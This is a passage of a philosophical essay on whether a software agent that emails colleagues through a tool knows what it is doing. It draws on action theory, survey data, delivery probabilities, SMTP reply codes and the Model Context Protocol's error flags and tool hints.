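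The argument works best for tasks that the agent is still carrying out. Suppose the agent is sending each colleague a separate message and has sent four. "I'm emailing the team" is true partly because the agent's plan will lead it to send the fifth. If the agent instead makes a single call to email ten addresses, its plan explains why it made the call, but whether the message reaches the ten inboxes depends mainly on whoever built and maintains the mail program. It is still no accident that the agent is right, but its idea of what it is doing explains much less of why it is right.

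The other argument is about reasons. People often explain one action by a larger one, as in "I'm moving my hands because I'm pumping water." John Hyman argues that a fact can be someone's reason only if she knows it, although Jonathan Dancy disagrees. If Hyman is right, and the man's reason for moving his hands is that he is pumping water, he must know that he is pumping water.

The agent could similarly explain that it is filling in the "cc" field because it is emailing the team. But it could also say that it is filling in the field because the user asked it to keep ten colleagues informed. That is a good reason, the agent can find it in its context, and it holds whether or not the mail server is working. The man at the pump could likewise say that he is moving his hands because he wants the cistern full. Unless such explanations are incomplete, the argument doesn't show that either of them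 must know the effect is under way.

### Paul's inference from intention and reliability

Sarah Paul thinks that people usually do know what they are doing, but that they infer it. Piñeros Glasscock (2020), in *Alienation or Regress*, sets out the inference as follows, where *A* is any action:

1. I intend to do *A*, in circumstances *C*.
2. If I intend to do *A* in circumstances *C*, then I am doing *A*.
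3. Therefore, I am doing *A*.

The circumstances include having the ability to do *A*, favourable conditions, and a history of doing what one intends. In an interview with Richard Marshall, *How far do you have to go before it's a crime*, Paul explains that the step from intention to belief is so quick and easy that people generally don't notice it. This is why their knowledge seems direct. A person can lose this knowledge if she has evidence that she will lack the ability, circumstances or willpower she needs.

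The first premise requires people to know their own intentions. On Paul's view, someone is entitled to say that she intends something because she has consciously decided to do it, and her inner speech is good evidence of what she decided. A model's written reasoning could provide similar evidence of what the model decided, as long as nobody else inserted it.

For the supplier's agent, the inference might run like this:

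1. I called the mail tool in order to email the team.
2. When I call this tool with valid addresses, it nearly always sends the message.
3. So I'm emailing the team.

The agent can support the second premise in a way that people rarely can. Besides the tool's documentation, its context may include a success rate supplied by an engineer or a record of its own earlier calls. Documentation alone isn't enough, because knowing what a tool is for doesn't tell the agent how often it works. A short record isn't conclusive either, since forty successes in a row are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of about 7%.

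Holmen (2017) objects that Paul's premises are too weak a basis for knowledge. This objection may be fair for people, since few people keep statistics on how often they do what they intend. It is less damaging for an agent that has made thousands of calls to one tool, if someone has checked the outcomes and the agent can access the figures.

Setiya raises a different objection. He thinks that acting intentionally necessarily involves some belief or confidence that one is doing so, but a person can always fail to draw an inference. Paul accepts that someone can therefore act intentionally without believing that they are. In Paul's view, a driver on autopilot may intend to take his usual route home but form no belief about signalling or turning right, because he has not made the inference.

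Piñeros Glasscock's own objection is to the second premise. Someone might generalise from her past that if she intends to take a walk after lunch, she will take one, just as she expects a fire to warm the room. But the fire will warm the room unless she interferes, whereas the walk will happen only if she takes it. If she treats the walk as settled by her record, she is looking at herself as a spectator would, like an addict who predicts that he will smoke today. Piñeros Glasscock calls such knowledge *alienated*.

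Alternatively, she might accept the premise because she knows that she will carry out her intention. If carrying it out is the same action as taking the walk, the premise depends on the conclusion and the inference is circular. If it is a separate action, she needs another inference to know that she will perform it, and so on without end.

Piñeros Glasscock illustrates alienation with Moria, who writes every intention in a diary and never departs from what she has written. When someone asks what she is doing that day, she looks it up and concludes that she is going to the gym. Her knowledge is alienated because she treats the question as closed, although going to the gym is still up to her. Checking the diary doesn't in itself make her knowledge alienated, since anyone may check a calendar.

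An agent that reads its plan and predicts that it will follow the plan is very like Moria. But the objection is much weaker once the call is complete. Whether the message is sent no longer depends on anything the agent has yet to do, and the mail program, like the fire, will carry on unless something interferes. The agent can then appropriately take a spectator's attitude towards the program.

Piñeros Glasscock also describes a runner who decides to turn left and assumes that a friend will follow. The runner's belief about the friend may well be knowledge, though where the friend turns is not up to the runner. The agent could have the same kind of knowledge about whether the mail program is sending its message. If so, it has no special authority about that part of what it is doing, because an engineer with the log and the success rate could reach the same conclusion, relying on the agent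 for at most the first premise.

### Setiya's appeal to know-how

Setiya agrees with Anscombe that people can know what they are doing without inferring it. On Setiya's view, according to Lillehammer's review of his essays in *Practical Knowledge*, to intend to do something is partly to be confident, at least to some degree, that one is doing it or will do it. This confidence doesn't need prior evidence of success. It counts as knowledge because the person also has the capacities and dispositions to do what she intends, which justify her confidence and make it *safe*, meaning that it could not easily have been false.

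The usual worry about such a view is that it makes knowledge of action too much like wishful thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who makes a jump he would not normally make, partly because he optimistically believes he will. His belief helped him succeed, but he didn't *know* that he would. Setiya can answer that this man lacks the skill, whereas a practised jumper, who may be just as confident, has a reliable ability. Critics may still object that she ought to have evidence of her ability before she trusts it. If she needs such evidence, Setiya's account is much closer to Paul's than it first appears.

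Reading the documentation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to know *how* to email people. Kearl (2023), in *What we know when we act*, describes a cyclist, Billy, who believes that one begins a right turn by steering right. In fact cyclists typically begin by steering left, and so does Billy, without noticing. He can turn a bicycle well but gives the wrong explanation of how to do it. Conversely, a model could recite the documentation correctly but put the addresses in the wrong field.

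One correct call is not enough either, as Hornsby's example of the two typists shows. For Setiya's account to apply, the agent must also succeed with longer lists and unfamiliar mail programs, and be able to recover from ordinary setbacks, such as an address that bounces.

The agent must also use its skill in the particular call. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes Gilbert Ryle's contrast between a clumsy person who tumbles by accident and a clown who tumbles on purpose. Only the clown uses his knowledge of how to tumble. If the harness has forced every character of a mail call, the agent hasn't used its skill, however skilled it is.

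I think the agent's confidence should also depend on the skill, and an engineer could test whether it does by removing the mail tool. If the model still wrote "I'm emailing the team", it would probably have written that whether or not it could send anything, so even when the sentence was true, it could easily have been false.

Another difficulty is that much of what makes the email arrive is outside the model. Suppose an engineer replaces the mail program with an unreliable one and doesn't tell the agent. The agent can write calls as well as before, but its confidence that the email will arrive is no longer safe, so on Setiya's account it has lost its knowledge though nothing in its context has changed.

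Setiya can accept this. As Lillehammer notes, a swimmer need not be aware of all the capacities that keep her from sinking. But then neither the agent nor a user reading its log can always tell whether the agent meets the standard.

### Davidson's minimum

Davidson's standard is much lower. Someone who acts intentionally only has to know what she is doing under one description that makes the action intentional. An agent that knows it is calling the mail tool can meet this standard, and it may be emailing the team intentionally without knowing that it is emailing anyone.

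The main objection, as with the retreat to trying, is that the minimum gives up Anscombe's claim to direct knowledge of events in the world. It is also little help to someone reading the agent's reports. If a user asks whether the team is being emailed, the agent can't answer by knowing what it is doing only under some other description. Davidson's condition is more useful for deciding whether the agent did something intentionally at all. For example, an agent whose whole call came from someone else's prefill might know nothing of the call until it read the text afterwards.

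According to Lillehammer, Setiya's requirement similarly allows that a person may do something intentionally without being confident that she is doing it, if she does it by doing other things that she is confident she is doing. So an agent that had just learned of trouble with the server could be emailing the team intentionally while confident only that it had called the tool.

### Knowing by watching

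Most people who do anything complicated watch what they are doing. Anscombe recognised this and concluded that they have two kinds of knowledge at once. Practical knowledge is the account they could give of what they are doing without relying on observation. Speculative knowledge is an account of what is happening to the material they are working on.

Schwenkler thinks this division is a mistake. He imagines that the man at the pump has heard that the pipe is often broken, but has a device that measures the poison in the house's water. As the man pumps, he sees the level rise, and this is how he knows he is replenishing the supply. If the level stopped rising, he would do something about it. His knowledge depends on perception, but he uses it to produce the thing he knows about. Schwenkler concludes that knowledge is practical because of what the agent does with it, whatever its source.

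Newstead (2009) defends Anscombe in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, arguing that her claim about observation makes sense once we give practical knowledge its proper place in the explanation. Kevin Falvey, also defending her, compares the role of perception to its role in following a mathematical proof. A reader has to see the lines on the page, but the theorem doesn't rest on any premise about what she saw. Schwenkler answers that perception is part of the man's justification. Asked how he knows he is replenishing the supply, the man would say, "Because I can see that I am," whereas the reader of the proof would cite only the steps of the argument.

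Michael Thompson suggests that people need perception to know what they have done, but not what they are doing. This may be true of someone who can keep going until the job is finished. But the man at the pump looks at the gauge to find out whether he is replenishing the supply *now*, which he isn't if the pipe is broken.

Others worry that someone who relies on perception is observing her action from outside. Schwenkler borrows an answer from O'Shaughnessy, who distinguished perceiving what one is doing from taking an observer's position. An observer waits to see what will happen and collects facts about it, whereas the man at the pump perceives the gauge as part of getting the job done. Grünbaum's *Perception and non-inferential knowledge of action* (2011) argues that perception can justify a person's knowledge of her action directly. If that is right, the man doesn't have to infer what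 he is doing.

Schwenkler's position seems stronger to me. If he is right, an agent can read what its tools return and still have practical knowledge. An agent that moves a pointer on a screen and uses each new image to decide on the next movement is much like the man with the gauge. So is an agent that reads an error message, finds the correct address and sends the email again. But an agent that writes "Done" whatever its tools return isn't using the result to guide anything.

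This doesn't support the agent's statement "I'm emailing the team" when it has not yet received a result. The agent is then like the man at the pump before he has looked at the gauge, and any grounds it has for its statement must come from somewhere else.

### Where the standards disagree

The differences between Paul, Setiya and Davidson are clearest when we vary what the agent has in its context. In each case, the agent has called a mail tool, meant to do so, and received no result.

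| The agent's situation | Paul: does it know it is emailing the team? | Setiya: does it know it is emailing the team? | Davidson's minimum: does it know what it is doing under some description? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is new to it, but it has a well-supported success rate | Yes, by inference | Only if its general skill with tools extends to this one | Yes, as calling the tool |
| It is skilled with a reliable tool, but has no information about how often the tool works | No, because it lacks the second premise | Yes, if it is suitably confident | Yes, as calling the tool |
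| It has read a credible report that the server is failing, though the email is going out | No, because the report defeats the inference | Probably not, because it should be less confident | Yes, as calling the tool |
| The server is down and it has no sign of this | No, because it isn't emailing anyone | No, for the same reason | Yes, as calling the tool |

In the second case, the agent knows more about what it is doing by Setiya's standard than by Paul's. Such cases could be common, because a model may acquire a skill in training without being able to recall or cite any record of how well it performed. A defender of Paul might reply that such a model's general information about mail programs is enough for the inference. If it is, the two standards will agree more often than the table suggests.

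Paul's standard has a practical advantage for judging an agent's report because other people can check the premises of the agent's inference. A user can ask why the agent made the call, where its success rate came from, and whether it has had any warning of trouble. To check the report against Setiya's standard, she would also have to test the agent's skill and find out how reliable the mail program is, and by then she would have most of what she needs to make the inference herself.

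Paul's standard is less convincing for the part of a task that is still up to the agent. Suppose again that the agent is writing to the ten colleagues one at a time and has made four calls. It can infer from the mail program's record that those four messages are on their way. But if the user asks whether it is going to write to the other six, it can decide to do so and make the fifth call. It shouldn't answer by estimating how often agents like it finish what they start.

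## Judging effects whose success is uncertain

Davidson set his standard low because he thought people often do things intentionally without knowing whether they are succeeding. His main example is the writer with the carbon paper. The supplier's agent is in a similar position when it puts ten addresses in the "cc" field of a single call. Much of the argument about the writer depends on how likely he is to succeed and what he can do if he fails, and we can quantify both for an email.

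### The writer and his carbon copies

A man writes on the top sheet of a stack of paper and carbon paper. He wants ten legible copies, so he presses hard so that the writing will go through to the last sheet. He can't see the lower sheets as he writes, and he isn't confident that the writing is reaching all of them. Davidson held that if the man is making ten legible copies, he is certainly making them intentionally.

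*Davidson on Practical Knowledge* (Hunter 2015) compares two essays in which Davidson used the example. In "Agency", the writer knows only that he is trying. In "Intending", he doesn't even believe with any confidence that he is succeeding. "Intending" also describes a man who writes a will to provide for his children. He may doubt until he dies that the will is going to work, but if he is in fact providing for his children in writing it, he is doing so intentionally.

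The example is meant to refute the thesis that if someone is doing something intentionally, he knows that he is doing it. The action has to be described the same way in both halves of the thesis. The writer knows he is pressing on a page, but that doesn't defend the thesis, because the question is whether he knows he is making ten copies.

Piñeros Glasscock points out in *Practical Knowledge and Luminosity* that Davidson's immediate target in "Intending" was the weaker claim that someone who acts with an intention must *believe* he is doing what he intends. If the example refutes that claim, it also refutes the thesis about knowledge, since knowing something involves believing it.

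The example is consistent with Davidson's own requirement that the writer know what he is doing under some description. Hunter argues that Anscombe's view was not very different. She accepted that people often fail to achieve what they ultimately want, and thought mistakes were rare only about the "more immediate descriptions" of what they do. For the supplier's agent, calling the mail tool is a more immediate description of what it does than copying in ten people.

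### Doing and having done

Falvey's example of the interrupted tea-making showed that someone can be doing a thing she never finishes. Falvey and Thompson use this difference between doing and having done to defend Anscombe. Her thesis is about what a person is doing, so the writer may know he is making ten copies without knowing he will end up with ten.

This has limits. Piñeros Glasscock notes that if someone flicks a stone at the top of a hill just hard enough to move it a few centimetres, the stone isn't rolling down to the bottom, because it would get there only by accident.

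Thompson applies the distinction to the writer. Normally a person who wants ten copies writes on the top sheet and then looks through the stack. If only six copies are legible, he puts those aside and writes again on the remaining sheets. He hadn't failed after the first attempt; he just hadn't finished. Throughout, he was making ten copies and could have known that he was, since he doubted only whether writing once would be enough. On this reading, Davidson's example doesn't count against the thesis.

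### Only one attempt

Suppose instead that the writer has only one attempt. Thompson and Small accept that he doesn't know he is making ten copies, because to know that, he would have to know that the writing is reaching the last sheet. But they deny that he makes them intentionally. Thompson compares him to someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins. Small compares him to an untrained runner attempting a four-minute mile, who can hope to succeed but is in no position to intend it.

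Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, objects that this confuses a success that surprises the agent with a success that is a fluke. Suppose a player names a number from one to six, rolls a die, and wins if any other number comes up. She wins five times in six and is hardly surprised when she does, but she doesn't win intentionally. By contrast, a dancer with stage fright may expect to get a difficult step wrong but still perform it intentionally if she gets it right.

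For Kirley, the question is whether the success comes from knowing how to do the thing, and a person can know how without knowing that she does. Kirley imagines Michelle, who hasn't practised for a long time, wonders whether she still knows how to play the *Moonlight Sonata*, and may sit down at the piano to find out. The writer could be in a similar position, because he uses the same skill on a thick stack as he would to make two or five copies.

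This is a good answer to the lottery comparison, but the one-shot writer is still an odd case, and people's intuitions about him differ. Other philosophers have therefore looked for examples where nobody would doubt that the person is in control.

### Cisterns, pumps and base hits

In Schwenkler's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts it, a man is filling one of several cisterns to poison the people in a house. He knows that some of the cisterns are broken but not which ones, and his happens to be sound. He can say why he is filling it, so he seems to be filling it intentionally, but the most he can claim is that he *thinks* he is filling it. His only luck is that the cistern is sound, and given that it is, it is no accident that his pumping fills it.

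Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis give a similar example in *Essentially Intentional Action*. A woman operates a water pump in the dark because her landlord, who often lies, has told her that it works. It does work. They argue that the distinction between doing and having done doesn't help here, because a person is replenishing the water only if she can start to replenish it, and with a broken pump she can't. So if she doesn't know that the pump works, she doesn't know that she is replenishing the water, even while she is doing it.

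Piñeros Glasscock changes Anscombe's example of the man who directs a building project without seeing it, making it even closer to the case of the supplier's agent. In this version, the man is giving orders today to the electrician, who carries them out perfectly, while every other worker is disobedient or incompetent. His beliefs about what the electrician is doing are true, but he would have formed the same sort of belief about any of the others and been wrong. An agent would be in this position if its mail tool happened to work but most of its tools did nothing and returned no error.

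The surroundings in these examples are unusual, but Shepherd and Carter (2022) argue in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action* that the same thing happens all the time in activities where even skilled people often fail. Their main example is a baseball batter trying to get a base hit, which means hitting a fast-moving ball so that the fielders can't stop him from reaching first base. In 2003 Albert Pujols got 212 base hits in 157 games. His batting average was .359, which means that he got a base hit in about 36% of the turns that count towards the average. The major-league average that year was .263.

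Shepherd and Carter think Pujols obviously got many of those hits intentionally, because he did better than other players through control rather than luck. But if he believed, as he swung, that he was getting a hit, it would be strange to say he knew it even when he was right, since he failed nearly twice as often as he succeeded. They conclude that intentional action is compatible with much more failure in similar circumstances than knowledge is. In one of their everyday examples, Beth intends to crack eggs without letting any run down the side of the bowl, and often fails.

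Kirley suggests that a defender of the thesis could resist some of the sporting examples. A player often has to choose without knowing what an opponent will do, so the choice is partly a guess. This seems fair about the batter, but it doesn't answer the egg example, and a supplier's agent that emails colleagues is usually more like Beth than like Pujols.

Carlotta Pavese offers a different defence, suggesting that the person need only know that she is *likely enough* to succeed. Shepherd and Carter reply with Ticha, a pessimistic basketball player who has a 50% chance of making a shot but thinks it is about 25%. If the ball goes in, she has made the shot intentionally, although her belief about her chances was false. Knowledge of the odds therefore seems unnecessary for intentional action. It is still useful to someone who has to report what she is doing, because an agent can know "this will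 probably reach all ten" without knowing "this is reaching all ten".

### The argument from safety

Many philosophers explain these cases by saying that the person's belief is true but not safe, meaning that it could easily have been false. Setiya's account relies on the same safety condition. In a standard example, a field is full of fake barns and has one real barn. A visitor who happens to point at the real one and says "That's a barn" is right, but she doesn't know that it's a barn, because she would have said the same about any of the fakes. The man at the cistern also has a true belief that could easily have been false.

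Piñeros Glasscock uses a version of this condition in an argument that doesn't rely on intuitions about unusual cases. In his story, Sisyphus has to mop the floors of the Underworld with water from a river that is clean at noon and gets gradually dirtier. By midnight the water is filthier than the floors. The argument divides the day into milliseconds:

1. At noon, Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floors.
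2. Assume that anyone who is intentionally doing something knows that he is intentionally doing it. Then Sisyphus knows at noon that he is intentionally cleaning.
3. He can't tell one millisecond from the next. So if he knows at one moment that he is intentionally cleaning, he must still be doing so a millisecond later, or his belief could too easily have been false.
4. He is therefore intentionally cleaning a millisecond after noon. By the assumption in step 2, he knows this too, and the same reasoning applies to every later millisecond.
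5. It follows that he is intentionally cleaning the floors at midnight, when he is only making them dirtier.

Piñeros Glasscock concludes that the assumption in step 2 is false. He thinks the same reasoning applies to trying. A tired volunteer who has agreed to keep moving her finger as she falls asleep will at some point still be trying to move it without knowing that she is. If he is right, people can't always be certain even that they are trying to do something.

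The argument doesn't show that knowledge of action is rare, since Sisyphus knows at noon what he is doing. He may not know near the point where his cleaning turns into something else. A software agent could reach a similar point if it sent messages all day through a mail server that was gradually failing.

Beddor and Pavese, in *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*, accept the argument but think the assumption was too strong. On their view, someone who is intentionally doing something must know that he is doing it, but need not know that he is doing it intentionally. If Sisyphus knows at noon that he is cleaning, it follows that he is cleaning a millisecond later, but not that he is cleaning intentionally, so the reasoning can't be repeated for the next millisecond. They think there is a last moment at which he cleans intentionally. Just after it, he is still cleaning but no longer knows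 that he is, so he is no longer doing it intentionally.

Anyone who gives this reply must deny that some actions can only be done intentionally. Anscombe thought greeting was one such action. If she was right, anyone who greets someone does so intentionally and must know it, and the argument works again with a series of greetings that gradually become less hearty.

Beddor and Pavese accept the consequence and offer a case of accidental greeting. Glen is abroad, and a taxi driver tricks him into believing that people there greet one another by waving the left hand, which is actually an insult. Glen means to wave his left hand at an acquaintance but confuses left with right and waves his right hand, which is the correct greeting, so he greets her only by luck.

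Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis answer that even if greeting can be accidental, *intentionally greeting* someone can't be. It makes no sense to say "I was walking intentionally, but I wasn't intentionally walking intentionally". They think lying also has to be intentional. If even one action has to be intentional, the argument from safety applies to it.

Whoever is right about greetings, Beddor and Pavese's reply to the Sisyphus argument doesn't deal with the cistern or the eggs, where nothing needs to change gradually. To keep their thesis, they would have to say that the man isn't filling his cistern intentionally, although he is pumping poisoned water into it in order to fill it. So the thesis that Davidson attacked is probably false, even if his own example doesn't prove it.

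A weaker claim may still be true. Schwenkler thinks people normally know what they are intentionally doing, and that some special circumstance explains why when they don't. Shepherd and Carter doubt that such circumstances are unusual. For an agent whose work depends on other people's software, these circumstances may be quite common.

### What people say about unseen successes

Vekony, Mele and Rose, in *Intentional Action Without Knowledge*, asked people without philosophical training about such cases. They didn't use Davidson's story, because many participants wouldn't have known what carbon copies were. They tested the thesis that someone who is intentionally doing something must either know *or be aware* that he is doing it, which is more cautious than the thesis Davidson attacked.

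In their first study, 250 adults in the United States each read one of five stories about a skilled player. In one, Andy makes 92% of his free throws in basketball. Just as the ball leaves his hands, lightning cuts the power, and he can't see or hear whether it goes in, though it does. Participants then rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

The second study used the same method with another 250 people and five stories about habits. In one, Suzy locks her door while thinking about her day. She isn't aware of doing it, and goes back from her car to check.

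| Average rating | Skilled shots | Habits |
|---|---|---|
| The person did it intentionally | 5.06 | 4.88 |
| The person knew he or she was doing it | 2.38 | 3.32 |
| The person was aware of doing it | 2.20 | 3.05 |

The results were similar in most of the stories. The main exception was a story about miniature golf, where the average rating for "intentionally" was 4.40, too close to the midpoint of 4 to rule out chance. In the second study, some participants said that the person did know or was aware of the action, perhaps because they didn't accept the story. When the researchers left those people out, the average for "intentionally" was 4.38, still significantly above the midpoint.

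A defender of the thesis could object to the wording. The participants judged whether Andy "intentionally sank the shot", which describes a completed action, and whether he knew at the time that he was sinking it. The story also told them that he was "completely unaware of whether he sank the shot", so their low ratings for knowledge and awareness partly repeat what they had just read. The high ratings for "intentionally" are more informative, because the stories left that question open.

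Vekony and colleagues argue that philosophers who depart too far from ordinary judgements may end up analysing a different concept from the one they started with, but they don't claim that a majority can settle whether the thesis is true. Surveys are better evidence about how people will understand a report. The results suggest that many users wouldn't take "the agent copied in ten people intentionally" to mean that the agent knew the copies had gone through. But the participants judged humans, and might judge software differently.

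### Ten addresses with and without a retry

To apply all this to the email, suppose that the agent has copied in a colleague once the server that handles her mail accepts the message. Each of the ten addresses accepts with probability 0.98, independently of the others. If the agent makes one call and can do nothing more, the probability that all ten accept is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

Now suppose that the agent sees any rejections and can retry each rejected address once, and that the retry is equally reliable and independent of the first attempt. An address then fails only if it rejects the message twice, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The probability that all ten accept becomes

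(1 − 0.0004)¹⁰ ≈ 0.996.

None of the philosophers discusses email, but their views about people suggest how each would classify "I am copying in ten people". The table covers the case in which all ten addresses eventually accept the message and the agent has the skill and the information about success rates that it needs.

| Position | One call, no retry (0.82) | Rejections visible, one retry each (0.996) |
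|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Intentional, whether or not the agent knows it | Intentional, whether or not the agent knows it |
| Thompson and Small | Not known, and so not intentional | Known and intentional, even if the first attempt misses someone |
| Kirley | Intentional if the success comes from know-how | Intentional if the success comes from know-how |
| Shepherd and Carter | Intentional, but probably not known | Intentional, and probably known |
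| Piñeros Glasscock | Probably not known, and intentional only if the agent has enough control | Normally both |
| Beddor and Pavese | Probably not known, and so not intentional | Known and intentional |

The entry for Beddor and Pavese depends on which of their answers to Davidson we use. They also suggest requiring only that the person know she is doing something that is a *possible* means to her end. An agent that knows it is calling the mail tool would meet this requirement, so it could be copying in ten people intentionally in both cases.

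The agent most plausibly copies in ten people intentionally in both cases, but knows it is doing so only in the second. A probability of 0.82 is almost the same as the chance of winning Kirley's game with the die, about 0.83. The player doesn't win intentionally, because nothing she knows how to do affects the roll. But the agent's success isn't just luck, because it chose the addresses and wrote a call that works as it should.

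It is harder to say exactly how likely success has to be for an agent to know what it is doing. Shepherd and Carter suggest that a reliable way of forming beliefs would have to be right at a rate closer to 0.9 than to Pujols's average, and 0.82 is not far below 0.9. But a user who heard "I'm copying in ten people" and took it to mean everyone was getting the message would be misled about once in every five or six emails.

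The agent may know that it is copying in each colleague without knowing that it is copying in all ten. If the probability of success is 0.98 for each colleague, it has good grounds for saying that it is copying in any particular one. But the doubts about the individual addresses add up when it makes a claim about all ten, just as an author can be confident of every sentence in her book and still expect the book to contain a mistake.

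The retry also affects what the agent can say while it works. Suppose the seventh address rejects the message because its server is busy. If the agent can retry, it is still copying in ten people, like the writer who has six good copies and goes back to the stack. If the retry fails too, the agent can say that it *was* copying in ten people but *has* copied in only nine.

Both figures depend on the assumption that rejections are independent, which may well be wrong for ten people at one company. If they all share a mail server that rejects everything 2% of the time, the probability that all ten messages are accepted is 0.98 even without a retry. A retry also won't help if an address no longer exists. If every rejection were permanent, the figure with a retry would still be 0.82.

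### Where the writer has an advantage

The writer can lift the top sheet at any time and look at the copies. The agent has to wait for a result or make another call. Either way, it receives text from other software, and that text may not establish that the message arrived.

Whether the agent gets a second attempt therefore depends partly on the harness and the mail tool. Suppose the agent intends to retry any address that rejects the message, but the tool returns only "Message queued." The agent then doesn't know which addresses to retry. If the harness ends the task at that point, the agent is like the writer who has only one attempt, even though it was willing to continue.

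Repeating the attempt is also riskier for the agent. If the writer goes over the stack again and makes too many copies, he can throw the extras away. If the agent resends the whole email because one address rejected it, nine people get it twice. The agent's copies also go straight to the recipients, whereas the writer can read his before handing them out. The man who now works for a competitor has a working address, so his copy counts towards the ten successes.

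## Working out what a returned result can establish

The mail tool returned "Message queued" in response to the agent's call. It might return this text as soon as it has checked the format of the request, or only after another company's mail server has accepted the message. The text is the same either way, so the agent needs other information to judge how much it can claim about what happened to the message.

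### Seeing, reading a gauge and being told

When someone sees a letter on a colleague's desk, the letter itself affects what she sees, and she can keep looking while somebody picks it up. Few returned results are like that. A screenshot comes closest, but software captures it at a single moment, and a frozen window looks the same in it as a live one.

Most results are more like instrument readings. The man at the pump in Schwenkler's example can trust his gauge because the reading depends on how much poison is in the water. The result "Message queued." works in much the same way, although it is a sentence. A programmer wrote it once, and the tool returns it whenever it reaches a certain line of code. Nobody looked at this particular email and concluded that it was in a queue. An engineer should therefore ask what makes the message appear and how often it appears when it shouldn't, as she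 would with a gauge reading.

Testimony is different because a speaker chooses what to assert. If a sub-agent returns "I've told everyone", it composed that sentence and could have written another. A result can also carry a person's testimony, as when a mail-reading tool returns a colleague's reply, "Thanks, noted." The tool may have fetched an old email, or the colleague may have noted the wrong date.

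Whether a returned result is more like testimony or a gauge reading affects what grounds the agent needs for relying on it. David Hume thought that people's trust in testimony rests on their experience of how often reports match the facts. Thomas Reid thought that people may believe one another unless they have a reason not to. Reid's view is harder to apply to an unfamiliar gauge, which might not be connected to anything. If "Message queued." is a reading, the agent needs some information about the tool, such as documentation or a record of past results, before it relies on the words.

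Whether a source is faulty or dishonest also affects how much its past accuracy shows. A faulty gauge's errors don't depend on what anyone wants, so its past error rate is a fair guide to the next reading. Past accuracy is a weaker guide when a server's operator is dishonest, because the operator can have it return a thousand accurate results and then a false one about an important email.

### From silence to an independent check

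Returned results fall into a rough order according to how much they support.

| What comes back | In the email example | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The harness stops waiting after thirty seconds | Very little beyond the call itself | Whether any software ran the call |
| An acknowledgement | "Message queued." | The tool received the request | Whether the message left |
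| The tool's own report of the effect | "Delivered to all recipients." | The tool's code reached the line that reports delivery | Whether that line runs only after a delivery |
| A read-back | A second call finds the message in the colleagues' mailboxes | The message was there when the tool looked | Whether anyone has read it |
| An independent check | A colleague phones the user about the new date | She has learned the date | Whether the others have |

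The order can change, since a careful report from a good tool is better evidence than a read-back that returns old data. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes the July 2026 version of the protocol, which requires servers to state how long a client may reuse a stored copy of certain data. Suppose the agent changes the date in the shared calendar and the harness answers its read-back from a copy made a minute earlier. The agent will find the old date and may try to fix an edit that worked.

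Some designs include a check from the start. In November 2026, the Model Context Protocol project announced a draft extension for file uploads in which the client sends a file straight to storage and the tool's server then checks storage (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### What a mail server takes on when it accepts a message

*RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008) specifies how mail servers pass messages to one another. A server answers each command with a three-digit code, and the first digit gives the outcome. A 4 means a temporary failure and a 5 means a permanent one. Either digit indicates that the requested action did not occur.

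Acceptance is less definite. If the server returns a code beginning with 2 after receiving the whole message, it takes responsibility for the message. It must deliver the message if the mailbox exists, keep trying for a reasonable time if a temporary problem prevents delivery, and notify the sender if it has to give up. The standard wording for code 250 is "Requested mail action okay, completed", but at this point the completed action is the handover to the server, and the recipients may not have received anything.

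The code is still good evidence that delivery will follow. An older rule, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Reliable Mail Receipt*, forbids a server from losing an accepted message for "frivolous reasons", such as a later crash.

If a server accepts a message for several recipients and then finds that it can deliver to only some of them, Klensin requires it to answer OK and to send a separate notice about the failed recipients. So when an agent copies ten people on an email, an OK is compatible with nine copies delivered and one lost. The notice goes by email to the message's return address, perhaps after the agent has finished its task. Unless a tool puts that mailbox's contents into the agent's context, the model receives no information about the failure.

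The message may also pass through several servers, each of which accepts it in turn. Klensin notes that a server sometimes has difficulty determining whether it is the last, because the message may still be forwarded. Even "final delivery" means only that the message has left the mail-transfer system. A server returns code 252 when it can't verify that the user exists but will take the message and attempt delivery.

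The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes these standards, has approved a successor to RFC 5321, according to IETF's *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*. The draft text in IETF's *SMTP* (2025) describes RFC 5321 as "very similar".

The model may never receive any of these codes. A mail tool can return "Message queued." before it has contacted a server, and the agent then has grounds to report only that the mail program has queued the message. If the agent received a 250 from the company's server, it could add that the server has accepted the message for delivery.

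### How the Model Context Protocol marks errors

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), which describes the protocol's current version, separates two kinds of error. *Protocol errors* are problems with the request itself, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist. *Tool execution errors* include failures of an outside service and arguments that break a rule, such as a departure date in the past. The server returns tool execution errors as ordinary results with the field `isError` set to `true`. Client programs should pass these on to the model, and may also pass on protocol errors.

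Every result also has a field called `resultType`. Its value is `"complete"` for an ordinary result and `"input_required"` when the server needs more information before it can finish. A value of `"complete"` means only that the server has finished answering, so the action may still have failed. The specification's example of a failed call has both `"resultType": "complete"` and `"isError": true`.

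An error flag is stronger evidence of failure than its absence is of success. The server sets `isError`, so the flag may be `false` when a failure occurs that the server's programmer forgot to handle. A tool can also declare a format for its results, and the client should check results against it. This check catches a missing field or a word where a number belongs, but it doesn't catch a result that reports ten deliveries when there were only nine.

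The protocol also lets a server describe how a tool behaves. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains the four "hints" in use:

| Hint | What it describes | Value assumed if the server omits it |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
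| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside people or systems | True |

These defaults are worst-case assumptions. Clients must treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. In the original discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered what use a client could make of a flag it couldn't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore hints from untrusted servers. The developers compromised by calling every flag a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

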